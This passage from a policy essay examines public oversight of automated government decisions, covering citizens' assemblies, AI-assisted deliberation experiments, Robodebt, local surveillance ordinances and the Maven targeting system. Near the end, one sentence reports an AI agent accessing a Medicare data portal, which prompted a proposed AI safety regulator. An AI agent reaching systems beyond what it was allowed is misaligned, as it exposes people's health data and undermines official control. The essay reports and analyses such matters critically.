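The most serious omission from this calculation is any value in being consulted. In the case with 5 million of harm, the assembly would be worth holding if consultation had a further value of 425,000, or 50 cents for each of the city's 850,000 people. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) gives some reason to think it has such a value. In the organisation's 2023 survey, people's confidence that they could take part in politics and be heard was the strongest driver of trust in government. However, an assembly gives only a few dozen people that experience, and the rest of the city may never learn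 that it took place.

According to the argument from political equality, the government owes people consultation whether or not they would pay 50 cents for it. No country cancels an election because the expected improvement in government is worth less than the cost of voting materials. But cost is one reason countries hold elections every few years instead of every month. So even on this view, a government can consider cost when deciding how often and in what form to consult people, but not as a reason never to consult them.

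### What a lottery-chosen group can represent

Cheaper panels are usually smaller, and a small panel is a less reliable guide to what the public would think. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *s* hold some view, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*)

With 100 people who are evenly divided, the margin of error is about ten percentage points. If 55 of 100 people favour a program, support in the whole population could plausibly be between 45% and 65%, so the vote does not show that most people would agree. With 40 people, the margin is over 15 points.

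Large majorities are more informative than narrow ones. On a panel of 100, a 75% vote has a margin of error of about 8.5 points, so even the low end of the range is well above half. Organisers often pass on only recommendations with at least 75% support, and mini-publics often reach such majorities. Kyi and colleagues cite a study by Lage and others in which three-quarters of the proposed policies had more than 90% support.

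These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the formula assumes that members make up their minds independently, while an assembly is designed for them to influence one another. One persuasive member or one bad briefing could sway everybody, and a second panel chosen the same way might reach a different verdict. Members also volunteer to take part. Organisers typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people, and those who accept are likely to be more interested in the subject than those who don't.

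Random panels can also miss small minorities. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a random sample of 100 people has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of including nobody from it, and a sample of 40 has a 67% chance. A panel would need about 300 members for a 95% chance of including at least one. This matters for automated decisions because a program may work well for nearly everyone but fail badly for a small group, such as people with a rare disability.

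Organisers can deal with part of this by holding a second lottery among the volunteers, with places reserved by age, sex, income and so on. That could guarantee the small group a seat. But one wheelchair user cannot speak for all disabled people, and 99 other members can outvote her. Kyi and colleagues therefore suggest separate assemblies for some groups. In one imagined case, the general assembly considers how websites may use visitors' data, and people who rely on accessibility features meet in their own assembly. This gives a minority more of a voice, but the organisers have to pay for a second assembly.

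A survey is a cheaper way to reach many people. In French-speaking Switzerland, the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) combines a survey of 734 residents with an assembly of 40, which produced 20 proposals. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of under four percentage points. The survey can show how common a worry is, and the assembly can work out what to do about it. Neither gives the public control, and Lafont's concern about deferring to a mini-public would remain even if its members were a perfect sample of the population.

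### Standing representatives and a citizens' track

For some decisions, a few experienced people may be more useful than a representative sample. In the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026), Anna Lenhart proposes that the US government recruit people who have been subject to automated decisions and involve them in overseeing the systems. Her model is the US Food and Drug Administration's Patient Representative Program. During the AIDS epidemic, patients campaigned for a say in drug development, and the agency began to appreciate what they knew. It now trains patients and involves them in decisions about how to design clinical trials, what to measure, and whether a drug's benefits justify its risks.

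Lenhart wants the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, to try the idea when agencies buy software for decisions about matters such as housing or jobs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would try it when writing technical standards, and Congress could add it to new laws. At a welfare agency, for example, two former claimants might sit with the officials who choose the software. Before anyone signed the contract, they could ask how many innocent people the agency would investigate because of the software.

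This should be much cheaper than an assembly for each system, because the government can train people once to work on many purchases. They would also know things that a random sample may not, such as what happens to a family when payments stop for two months. But Lenhart herself warns of tokenism and exploitation, and a claimant who has attended 30 purchasing meetings may also start to think like an official. The proposal would more clearly improve decisions than make them democratic, because other claimants did not elect the participants, who can inform the agency about their concerns but have no mandate to approve a system for them.

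Other proposals would spread the cost by deliberating internationally. The campaign behind Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance* wants to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. It published a white paper in July 2026, followed by recommendations for the next United Nations dialogue on the subject, and has since held workshops on a toolkit for community assemblies. A shared toolkit could save local organisers from preparing everything from scratch. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) goes further and proposes a citizens' assembly for all of humanity, independent of AI companies and national governments.

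One global assembly is cheaper than 200 national ones, but a small one would leave many countries without a member. The Netherlands has about 0.2% of the world's people, so a random sample of 100 would have roughly an 80% chance of including no Dutch member. Such an assembly might reasonably discuss how fast companies should develop AI, but it could contribute little to a decision about a Dutch benefits algorithm.

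### Using AI to include more people

Collecting opinions from a large public is fairly easy, but using them is not. In *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, Wichers describes the Great National Debate that the French government held in 2019 after the Yellow Vest protests, with around 10,000 town-hall meetings and 1.9 million online contributions. She concludes that hearing more people did not mean hearing them better.

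Part of the difficulty is time. If 10,000 people each contribute one idea to an online discussion, and it takes ten seconds to judge an idea, each participant would need nearly 28 hours to judge them all, about as long as the Snohomish assembly took. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, argues that nobody can manage a discussion of this size by hand, so algorithms have to choose which ideas each participant sees and how to summarise the result. A government that uses such a discussion to oversee its algorithms therefore also needs to oversee the ones that run the discussion, because a ranking that favours ideas with early support, for instance, may keep participants from seeing a good idea that arrives late.

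The best-known experiment with AI in deliberation is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. One language model drafts statements that might express a group's common view, and another predicts how much each member will agree with them. Members rate and criticise the drafts, and the system revises them. In tests with more than 5,700 people, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and group members' views moved closer together on divisive subjects such as Brexit and immigration.

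AI can also save time before people meet. Fulay and colleagues used an AI interviewer to hold more than 90 voice interviews of 45 minutes each in two days. People could then explore a chart of the interviewees' predicted views on a policy and listen to them describe the experiences behind those views. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, the group's decisions went against what participants wanted. Those who had used the chart trusted the process more and thought the decisions more legitimate, but they were not consistently more willing to engage with people who disagreed.

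### Agents that speak for people

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. The team, from Google DeepMind, hopes this will let people contribute to many more discussions than they could attend. This could save participants a lot of time, since they only had to answer three questions in the version the team tested.

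The team began with simulations in which AI played both the people and their agents. In 1,000 discussions of rules for groups of AI agents, all the participants agreed almost immediately. This was a weak test, so the team switched to a task that forced a conflict, in which each group had to divide a budget among four priorities. For privacy, for example, the priorities included limiting government surveillance and paying people for their data.

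The researchers then measured how close the final budget came to what each simulated person wanted. They added up the differences between the two budgets, halved the total and subtracted it from 100. If someone wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four priorities, and the group settles on 25 for each, the differences add up to 40 and the score is 80.

In 5,947 of these discussions, agents had more influence if they were told to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific percentages. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, and agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those running on four other models. Telling agents to argue more analytically made no significant difference.

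In a second set of 6,000 discussions, which used only Google's models, taking part raised a simulated person's score by about six points compared with the budgets of groups they weren't in. Each extra ten words per message raised the score by 0.36 points, and each step down a ten-point scale of cooperativeness raised it by 0.34. If these effects are linear, going from the shortest messages to the longest adds 3.4 points, and going from the most cooperative setting to the least adds 3.1. Together, these gains are about as large as the gain from having an agent in the discussion at all. A person who knows how to instruct an agent could therefore gain a considerable advantage over one who doesn't.

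The main experiment involved real people. Anthis and colleagues preregistered it, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses in advance, and recruited Americans through an online survey platform with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. After excluding 68 people who failed an attention check, they had 746 participants. Each tried three ways of setting a budget, in random order:

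- **Single AI:** one AI interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone.
- **Agents:** an AI agent interviewed the participant and then represented them in a discussion with other agents.
- **Direct discussion:** the participant joined the discussion in person.

On a ten-point scale, average satisfaction was 6.1 with the single AI, 6.9 with agents and 7.6 with direct discussion. The paper reports that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. Agents and direct discussion did not differ significantly on fairness.

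The 68% comes from the most favourable of three measures of satisfaction, a questionnaire that participants completed after each process. On that questionnaire, agents scored 0.26 standardised units above the single AI, and direct discussion scored 0.38 above it. The equivalent figure is 58% when participants compared the three processes side by side, and only 40% for ratings during the discussions. Agents still did better than the single AI on every measure, but "about half the gap" would be a more cautious summary for satisfaction.

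A larger problem is that the direct discussion included only one human. The other four speakers were AI agents playing invented people, and some participants found it hard to keep up with them. Because no participant deliberated with another citizen, the study cannot show that agents come within 18% of the fairness of a citizens' assembly. When the researchers asked participants to compare agents with a discussion among humans, which they had not experienced in the study, opinion was evenly split.

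Participants also changed their own views, moving an average of 15.4 percentage points of their budget after direct discussion and 13.9 after agents had discussed it for them. This suggests that people can learn something from a debate they did not attend. But 80% were moderately or extremely worried that somebody could manipulate such a system, and one participant felt that the agent had been "steamrolled". Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than to replace it.

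### Whether cheap deliberation is still democratic

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, would keep language models out of formal democratic decisions even if the models predicted people's views perfectly. One reason they give is that people who lose a majority vote can understand the process and see that they lost. If an AI system combined everyone's views into a policy, they could not inspect how it did so, and running it again might give a different answer. They also think that citizens change one another's minds by meeting, and that this is valuable in itself and lost when they delegate to AI.

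The worry about people who lose a vote has a fairly simple remedy, which is to have AI help people draft proposals and let the people, or an elected council, vote on them in the ordinary way. The experiment by Fulay and colleagues also suggests that a well-designed tool can make losers more willing to accept a result, although a decision can feel legitimate without being so. The loss of contact between citizens has no such remedy. The participants represented by agents changed their views, but they never had to explain themselves to somebody who would suffer from their preferred policy.

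Lazar and Manuali are more hopeful about summaries of public comments, provided the summaries are accurate. They cite a test in which language models subtly but significantly changed the meaning of comments sent to an American agency. Those models are now old, and newer ones may well do better. But such errors would still matter, because a summary that omits rare opinions could leave out the only comment from a group that the software harms. An agency can guard against this by publishing the original comments and letting people check the summary against their own.

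Wichers objects that the designers of the Habermas Machine built it to produce agreement, and so decided in advance that a group should want agreement. A claimant who thinks her town should not score people for fraud at all may not want a statement that everyone can accept. Wichers prefers tools that inform politics and leave the decision to people who are accountable to voters. Her example is Team Mirai, a Japanese party whose chatbot answered more than 38,000 questions and collected over 6,000 suggestions before an election in 2026. The party still had to choose which concerns to take up, and voters could judge its choice.

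A more radical criticism applies to mini-publics with or without AI. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) argue that mini-publics depoliticise public questions by turning conflicts between groups into problem-solving exercises for individuals. They helped at a 2023 European Union citizens' panel on virtual worlds, where the organisers gave participants virtual-reality goggles, and report that its recommendations were very friendly to business. In their view, making such panels larger or cheaper would not solve the problem, because people with little power need parties, unions and movements that can fight for them, and AI owned by a few large companies is unlikely to provide these.

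The history of SyRI supports the case for organised groups. Campaign groups and their allies stopped that system, and it is hard to imagine a panel of 40 strangers doing the same. Organisations can also stay involved for years, while an assembly disbands after its last weekend.

Mini-publics do not have to displace mass politics. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on abortion had 99 randomly chosen members, and its proposals went to a referendum in which about 66% of voters approved them. The assembly helped start a national debate that everyone could join. No party or movement is likely to campaign on the risk threshold of a single welfare agency, so without a small panel, perhaps nobody outside the agency would consider it.

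## What happens when officials do not want oversight

A cheap citizens' panel achieves little if officials refuse to convene it or ignore its recommendations. Officials control the documents, the budget and the timetable, so they can often defeat a reasonable demand for oversight by waiting, though their resistance is not an argument against oversight. Three American local governments and Australia's Robodebt scheme show how officials resist oversight and what has sometimes made them give way.

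### Why officials avoid scrutiny

Savings from a new system tend to appear in a budget before the harm appears in scattered households. The Australian government's May 2026 budget forecast savings of A$37.8 billion over four years from the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disabled people's support, according to SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026). Those changes go well beyond software, though the government is also bringing automated tools into the scheme. A minister can announce such a figure before anything has changed. If an automated tool later refuses people support they need, nobody will total their losses unless the agency has chosen to count them.

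The people harmed by automated decisions are often poor, ill or under suspicion, and they rarely decide elections. Scrutiny can also embarrass the official who allows it, sometimes more than secrecy would.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an official can let outsiders review a program before launch. If they find a serious flaw, she suffers some embarrassment now, which counts as 1. If she refuses the review, the same flaw may come out later as a scandal that is *L* times as bad for her, but there is only a chance *q* that this happens while she is still in the job. Leaving aside what the review costs, it is in her interest only if

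*q* × *L* > 1

If *q* is 20%, the later scandal has to be more than five times as bad for her as the early embarrassment. The formula includes neither the chance that the program is faulty nor the harm to claimants, so a purely self-interested official might refuse a review even of a program she strongly suspects is broken.

This picture is crude, because many officials care about claimants and some resist outsiders for honest reasons. They may think that a review would delay a good program or help people cheat it. Others are just not used to the idea. Pandey and Saxena report that one public-sector director said sharing power "feels a little foreign". Still, under the formula, a higher *q* or *L* might change an unwilling official's mind. Auditors and journalists raise *q* by making it more likely that a flaw comes out in time, and personal consequences raise *L*.

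### Three American local governments

Pandey and Saxena's study of Allegheny County, Detroit and Oakland compares official records of public participation with what residents and campaigners said elsewhere.

| | Allegheny County | Detroit | Oakland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Child maltreatment score | Facial recognition | Police surveillance technology in general |
| How the public took part | Six project meetings | Hearings before the city council | Review by a volunteer commission |
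| Power to refuse | None for the public | Council vote in 2020, three years after the first contract | Council vote, required by law before purchase |
| Main weakness | Affected families absent from the record | Emergency exception in the 2021 law | No full-time staff, and alleged refusal to hand over documents |

Allegheny County did more than most agencies. It spent four years preparing its tool, put the work out to tender, and commissioned an outside ethical review and later evaluations. It began using the tool in August 2016. But it consulted mostly professionals. The county's process evaluation lists caseworkers, supervisors, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. When data came up at community meetings, presenters explained that the tool used only information the county already owned.

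The official documents leave out the complaint about treating poverty as a sign of danger. It did reach someone close to the project, though apparently after the launch. Brown and colleagues recorded the complaint in a 2019 study, and Rhema Vaithianathan, who co-wrote that study, had also co-written the county's 2017 report on developing the model.

The ethical review did not address whether poverty belongs in the score either. According to the review, it was hard to imagine an ethical argument against using the most accurate tool available. But a tool can predict very well which families the agency will see again partly because the agency watches poor families more closely. The county's later evaluation measured accuracy and racial disparities. An independent study by Cheng and colleagues found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity in investigation rates between Black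 and white children, which caseworkers reduced to 9%. These measurements are useful, but they do not show whether the score should include poverty.

Nothing in this account suggests that the county set out to silence families. Resistance to oversight was more obvious in Detroit, where the police had bypassed the council in 2017. By 2020 civil rights groups had formed a coalition against the contract with DataWorks Plus, a facial recognition company. Tawana Petty, one of the organisers, told the council that the city was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councillor James Tate answered that victims of crime wanted "any and all tools" that might bring justice. On 29 September 2020 the council voted to extend the contract.

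Pandey and Saxena object that Tate treated a charge of racial injustice as one preference among others, which the council could outweigh. Tate did not answer Petty's argument. But victims of crime are also members of the public, and an elected council that hears both sides and votes for one does roughly what supporters of prior authorisation ask. The police's decision to bypass the council in 2017 is a much clearer failure of oversight than the opponents' defeat in 2020.

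The opponents did gain some oversight in 2021, when Detroit passed an ordinance requiring a public hearing and a council vote before the police deploy new surveillance technology. The ordinance makes an exception for "exigent circumstances", meaning emergencies. Petty complained that the police would decide for themselves what counts as an emergency, that the council would approve the use in closed session, and that repeated extensions could defeat the policy.

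Oakland's residents won their law earlier. They had organised against the Domain Awareness Center, a surveillance project at the city's port, and in January 2016 the city set up the Privacy Advisory Commission. A later ordinance, amended in 2021, requires the council to get the commission's advice before giving approval. The city also adopted a set of privacy principles written by campaigners. Secure Justice, a campaign group that Pandey and Saxena describe as the commission chair's own, brought the lawsuit over missing documents. The chair had to go to court to get information that, by his side's account, the law already entitled the commission to see.

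According to Pandey and Saxena's October 2026 account, both ordinances still require council votes. Their most recent source on Oakland is a 2024 surveillance report to the council. Twenty-five American jurisdictions had passed similar laws by 2021. Since then, some local governments have responded to public resistance by tightening their rules on public input, while others have moved to stop local review altogether.

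### The legibility trap

Pandey and Saxena call their explanation for these failures the "legibility trap". They borrow the idea of legibility from the political scientist James Scott, who argued in 1998 that states simplify the people they govern into categories that officials can record and administer. The trap works like this:

1. An agency can account only for the public input that it has recorded.
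2. It chooses the categories for recording input before it meets anyone.
3. Objections that would stop the system altogether do not fit those categories, so they drop out of the record.

Suppose the invented welfare agency holds a meeting about its risk score and gives staff a form with spaces for comments on accuracy, data security and translation. A claimant says that her town should not score people for fraud at all, and the clerk writes "general concern". The agency later reports, truthfully, that 60 residents attended and that it acted on most of their suggestions. Her objection can disappear from the record without anyone lying or even disliking her, which is why Pandey and Saxena think that better facilitators and longer reports will not solve the problem.

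The idea fits Allegheny County very well. It also leads to some sensible advice that is easy to adopt, such as making agencies publish every demand not to use a system, along with their reply. Pandey and Saxena add that testifying for years without a real answer takes away some of people's capacity to act politically, which they regard as a harm in itself. Their evidence is thin, mostly Petty's remark that she was "beyond exhausted", but the harm is plausible.

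Oakland is a harder test. Pandey and Saxena say that the city partly escaped the trap because of four features of its system:

- The law allowed a binding refusal before any particular consultation began.
- The commission was independent of the police.
- The police had to justify the technology, so residents did not have to prove it harmful.
- The duty to report continued every year.

On their account, the trap then reappeared in a new place. Oakland's officials could no longer ignore opposition, but they could still fail to comply with the law. This defence makes the theory rather too flexible, because a trap that can also take the form of an understaffed commission or a missing document could explain almost any failure. A shortage of money and an alleged breach of the law explain these two problems well enough, and neither problem has much to do with the categories on a form.

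The evidence for Oakland's success is also weaker than it looks. It comes largely from the wording of the ordinance, and Pandey and Saxena name no technology that the council refused because of the commission. The commission only advises, so the power of "binding refusal" lies with the council, and Detroit's 2021 law gives its council a similar vote. Pandey and Saxena mention that Oakland's ordinance also had an emergency clause, which its supporters immediately recognised as a way round the law, but they count such a clause heavily only against Detroit.

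Despite these doubts, their practical conclusion is plausible. The contrast between Allegheny County's meetings and Oakland's ordinance suggests that residents need a legal power to rely on before they take part. They say a single case would refute them if good participatory design had held a public system to account with no legal authority behind it. They report finding no such case in the research they reviewed, though three cases cannot show that none exists.

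### How Robodebt produced false debts

The legal power to check an agency from outside is no help if nobody uses it in time, as Australia's Robodebt scheme shows. The scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, was meant to recover overpaid benefits. It compared the incomes claimants had reported with tax office data, using income averaging (The New Daily (2023)). Claimants reported their earnings each fortnight, but the tax data covered much longer periods. The scheme spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights and treated a mismatch as a sign of overpayment.

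An invented example shows what went wrong. A woman is out of work for 13 fortnights, correctly reports no income and receives a benefit of A$600 a fortnight. She then finds a job, earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights of the year and claims no benefit. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 income evenly across the year, which gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she had no job.

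Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200. On an income of A$1,000 she would have lost A$400 of her benefit each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, the program therefore finds that she owes

13 × (1,000 − 200) × 0.5 = A$5,200

A woman who owes nothing may need payslips from a job she left years ago to prove it. Averaging is reliable only for people whose income hardly changes from one fortnight to the next, and people who move in and out of benefits are among the least likely to have a steady income.

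This flaw was not technical and was easy to explain. A small panel of claimants with irregular work would very probably have noticed it, and the panel would have cost little compared with the harm. So expense and complexity cannot excuse the lack of oversight.

### The warnings and the end of the scheme

Some officials knew the decisive objection to Robodebt before the scheme began. In June 2014 the Department of Human Services, which later ran it, described the scheme's main features in an internal minute that did not identify the law as an obstacle. The Department of Social Services then took its own legal advice and learned in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". According to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, the royal commission into Robodebt later found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time.

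APRA (2024), Australia's banking and insurance regulator, writes in its overview of the commission's report that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Several oversight bodies held inquiries, and an appeals tribunal rejected averaging in many individual cases. The scheme still continued until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. This is strong evidence that claimants can win appeals while the rule that harmed them stays in place.

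Litigation finally ended the scheme, which the Federal Court found unlawful in late 2019. The government halted it that November and later reduced the debts to zero. The prime minister apologised in June 2020, and the government settled with the victims for A$1.2 billion the same year.

Published figures for the damage differ, partly because they count different things. The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or up to about A$4,300 each on average, according to the trade publication Mortgage Business. It collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or nearly A$2,000 each on average. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, but that statement comes from a government whose political opponents had run the scheme. These figures don't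 measure the fear that the notices caused. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving them.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) heard 115 witnesses, obtained more than 958,000 government documents and made 57 recommendations in its July 2023 report. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found the scheme "neither fair nor legal". In her preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, she remarked on how little interest there seemed to have been in whether it was lawful. She described a "quest for savings" and, more seriously, "dishonesty and collusion". Her account fits the incentives well, although one scandal cannot show how often officials behave like this.

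Holmes also recommended criminal and civil investigations of individuals, in a chapter that remained sealed for nearly two and a half years. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*, all the investigations were complete by the time the public could read it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) published its report on six people in March 2026, after deciding not to hold public hearings. Claudia Weisenberger complains in an article on a later welfare reform that nobody has faced prosecution. Prosecution is not always the right response to a bad policy, but a future official choosing between a quiet launch and an awkward review will notice that getting an answer took more than a decade and that, by Weisenberger's account, no criminal case followed.

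### Australia's slow response

Holmes asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, she also wanted a body to "monitor and audit" automated decisions for fairness, bias and ease of use. Brookes' *Govt urged to act on automated decision-making reform* reports that the government agreed in 2023 to consider the framework. It could keep that promise without passing a law.

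Officials then held a low-cost consultation. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they met 46 stakeholders, including disability groups, welfare advocates, unions and academics. They also received over 40 submissions and 20 replies to a short survey. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024) reports the results under the headings "We asked", "You said" and "We did". In an August 2025 update under "We did", the department wrote that it will use the feedback. The consultation closely fits Pandey and Saxena's idea of well-documented participation, although the advocates here did not object to the aim of the reform.

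In July 2026, six Australian ministers published a list of priorities for AI safety. One was a framework, which the attorney-general would lead, to regulate how federal agencies automate decisions (Carolino, 2026, *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care*). The announcement did not come with a bill.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. The government had accepted the commission's recommendations on automation without implementing them, she said, and "automation is causing real problems once again" (Wright (2026), in *No more Robodebt*). Her Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill would require agencies to

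- assess the risks before they automate a significant decision,
- tell people when a program has affected a decision about them, and explain it,
- let a human override high-risk systems, and
- list their systems on a public register.

The bill would also generally stop agencies from automating discretionary judgments and would give the Commonwealth Ombudsman power to audit. It does not provide for a public vote on each system. The ombudsman's audits are important because most of the bill's safeguards help people challenge decisions, and agencies carry out the risk assessments themselves.

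The government last updated its AI policy in December 2025. Chaney (2026) rightly objects in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* that the policy does not cover automation without AI, such as the simple arithmetic behind Robodebt. The most demanding rules would therefore not apply if the same scheme started tomorrow. A separate guide from the ombudsman does cover such systems, but agencies can ignore it.

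Chaney's bill has made no visible progress. At the end of November 2026, OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on an independent parliamentary tracking site, still listed it as before parliament and showed no stage after the day it was introduced. Of five other Chaney bills listed there, none had passed and four had dropped off the parliamentary agenda. Bills from independents seldom become law without government support, so hers is probably more useful as pressure on the attorney-general than as future legislation.

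Lack of public concern does not explain the delay very well. Chaney's survey of her Western Australian constituency received 761 responses. More than 80% of respondents were uncomfortable with the government using automated systems to help make decisions, and nearly 80% wanted mandatory rules in law. People who answer an MP's survey about automation are not a representative sample of Australians, and many respondents had perhaps heard of Robodebt only through the headlines. But even a much smaller majority would give the government little reason to think the public opposed new rules.

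### Automation without an override

Agencies have kept automating while the framework is pending. Since late 2025, a tool has set the level of home support that older Australians receive, using findings that a human assessor enters after examining the person. Staff cannot change the result, even when they think it is wrong.

An applicant can ask for a review, which may take up to 90 days, but according to Chaney the reviewer can only reassess the person and enter the new answers into the same program. She expected the NDIS to work similarly, with even a tribunal able only to order a new assessment. This seriously limits what an appeal can correct, because if the program gives too little weight to dementia, for example, a new assessment will repeat the mistake.

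Overrides let officials treat similar people differently, and Green's evidence suggests that officials often override software at the wrong times. These are reasons to restrict routine overrides by front-line staff, but they do not justify a ban that would also prevent an independent tribunal from correcting a result after hearing the evidence.

Parliament passed the NDIS changes on 18 and 19 August 2026, and they became law the next day. Weisenberger (2026), in *Robodebt encore?*, claims that the act hands decisions to a computer program and removes the right of appeal. Her article is openly hostile to the changes and mentions denials about automation, so the claim is best treated as disputed. The Senate voted 28 to 12 for the bill, but as with SyRI in the Netherlands, a vote on a statute does not show that legislators examined the software that would carry it out.

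The government and advocates also disagree over automated penalties for jobseekers. The government began suspending some of the most severe penalties more than two years ago because of IT errors and failures to implement social security policy properly, and in October 2026 it confirmed that they would resume the following week. The employment department promised "necessary IT changes" and better guidance and training, but advocates replied that it had not shown how it had fixed unfair and unlawful decisions (Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*). The department may well have fixed them, but publishing test results, as Green would require before a launch, would let outsiders check before anyone loses a payment.

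### Where political will came from

Officials did sometimes give way in these cases. A court ended Robodebt after tribunal decisions and years of criticism had failed to, much as a court ended SyRI. Litigation has the advantage that a government cannot decline to take part. It also leads to quick action when money is owed. On 10 September 2026, three days after Chaney presented her bill, the government introduced one to ensure that people who received payments from a second Robodebt class action would not lose benefits as a result. It became law on 18 September, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). That bill was narrower and much less controversial than Chaney's, but it shows that parliament can move quickly when ministers want a law.

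Scandal also helped, combined with party competition. The Labor Party promised a royal commission into Robodebt before it won the 2022 election, and it had a strong incentive to do so because its opponents had run the scheme. A party gains much less from restricting its own departments. This may explain why the same government set up a thorough inquiry within months but had still not legislated on automated decisions more than three years after the inquiry reported. In November 2026 it proposed an AI safety regulator after an AI agent accessed a Medicare data portal (iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*), another scandal for which someone outside the government could be blamed.

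Organised groups can use a scandal to win a lasting rule. Oakland's campaigners used the fight over one surveillance project to obtain a law covering later ones, and Detroit's coalition lost a vote in 2020 but won an ordinance the following year. Both cities had unusually determined activists, and Oakland's had legal expertise. A family given a risk score in a small county may have no coalition to join. The two cases are also weak evidence of how often pressure works, because researchers and journalists seldom write about systems that nobody organised against.

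A duty that applies before a system starts protects such a family better, because it does not depend on anyone noticing the harm. Robodebt was already illegal in 2015, but nobody had to show that it was legal before launching it. Holmes recommended that new policy proposals state whether they need a change in the law and include the underlying legal advice, which would cost almost nothing. With this rule in place in 2014, ministers might have seen the lawyers' objection before they approved the scheme, unless officials were prepared to hide it from them.

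When officials need approval before they can use a technology, delay also hurts them instead of wearing out their critics. The weak points in Detroit and Oakland suggest how to keep that advantage. The ordinance could define what counts as an emergency, and any emergency exception could expire after 30 days unless the council votes in public to extend it. A commission could have paid staff, and a technology could automatically lose its approval if the police failed to hand over documents the commission requested. Under that rule, Oakland's volunteers would have had less need for a lawsuit, because the police would have had to produce the documents to keep using their equipment.

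## Decisions on which the public cannot deliberate

Public deliberation is sometimes impossible even when officials are willing and there is money to pay for it. Some decisions take a second, which leaves no time for debate. Secrecy, the number of decisions and opaque software can each prevent deliberation too, and some of the people affected may have no vote. How much each obstacle limits deliberation depends on whether the public wants to discuss a single case, the rule for all cases or the choice to automate.

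| Obstacle | Single case | Rule for all cases | Choice to automate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Impossible beforehand | Possible | Possible |
| Secrecy | Impossible in public until the secret expires | Partly possible | Possible, unless the system itself is secret |
| Number | Impossible, except for a sample | Possible | Possible |
| Opacity | Often impossible | Possible for goals, tests and error rates | Possible |
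| No vote | Hard for foreigners and children, impossible for future people | The same | The same |

An official's claim that the public cannot deliberate about a system is therefore usually true only of single cases. Even a rule that the public could discuss may be hard to write well or enforce, as the American use of AI in the Iran war illustrates.

### Maven and the Minab school

The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other data to recommend targets. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That is one every 86 seconds on average. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify its top-priority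 targets and help choose the weapons. The public could not have debated each strike, because there was no time and a debate would have warned Iran.

One strike that day hit a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. American databases still listed the site as military. Reporters agree that this information was out of date, but their sources give different accounts of AI's role in the mistake.

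Officials who spoke to Bloomberg about an unreleased Pentagon review blamed bad intelligence, old satellite images and too much trust in Maven, according to Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. Some users had expected Maven to flag stale records, though it is not clear why. CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), said instead that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets did contain alerts, and that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people rather than software. Palantir told Bloomberg that its software had not been shown to be at fault, and that it was not responsible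 for the data in Maven or for spotting gaps in the intelligence.

Palantir's denial is compatible with much of this, since software can work as designed and still pass a wrong record to people who trust it too much. The disagreement about alerts matters more, because each version calls for a different rule. If users got no warning, the Pentagon should have bought software that gives one. Palantir has since added a feature that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence and has reportedly caught some. If officials saw warnings and ignored them, another alert would do little good, and the rule should instead keep a target off the list until somebody has checked it again. The Pentagon's review might settle which version is true, but the Pentagon had not released it by 26 November.

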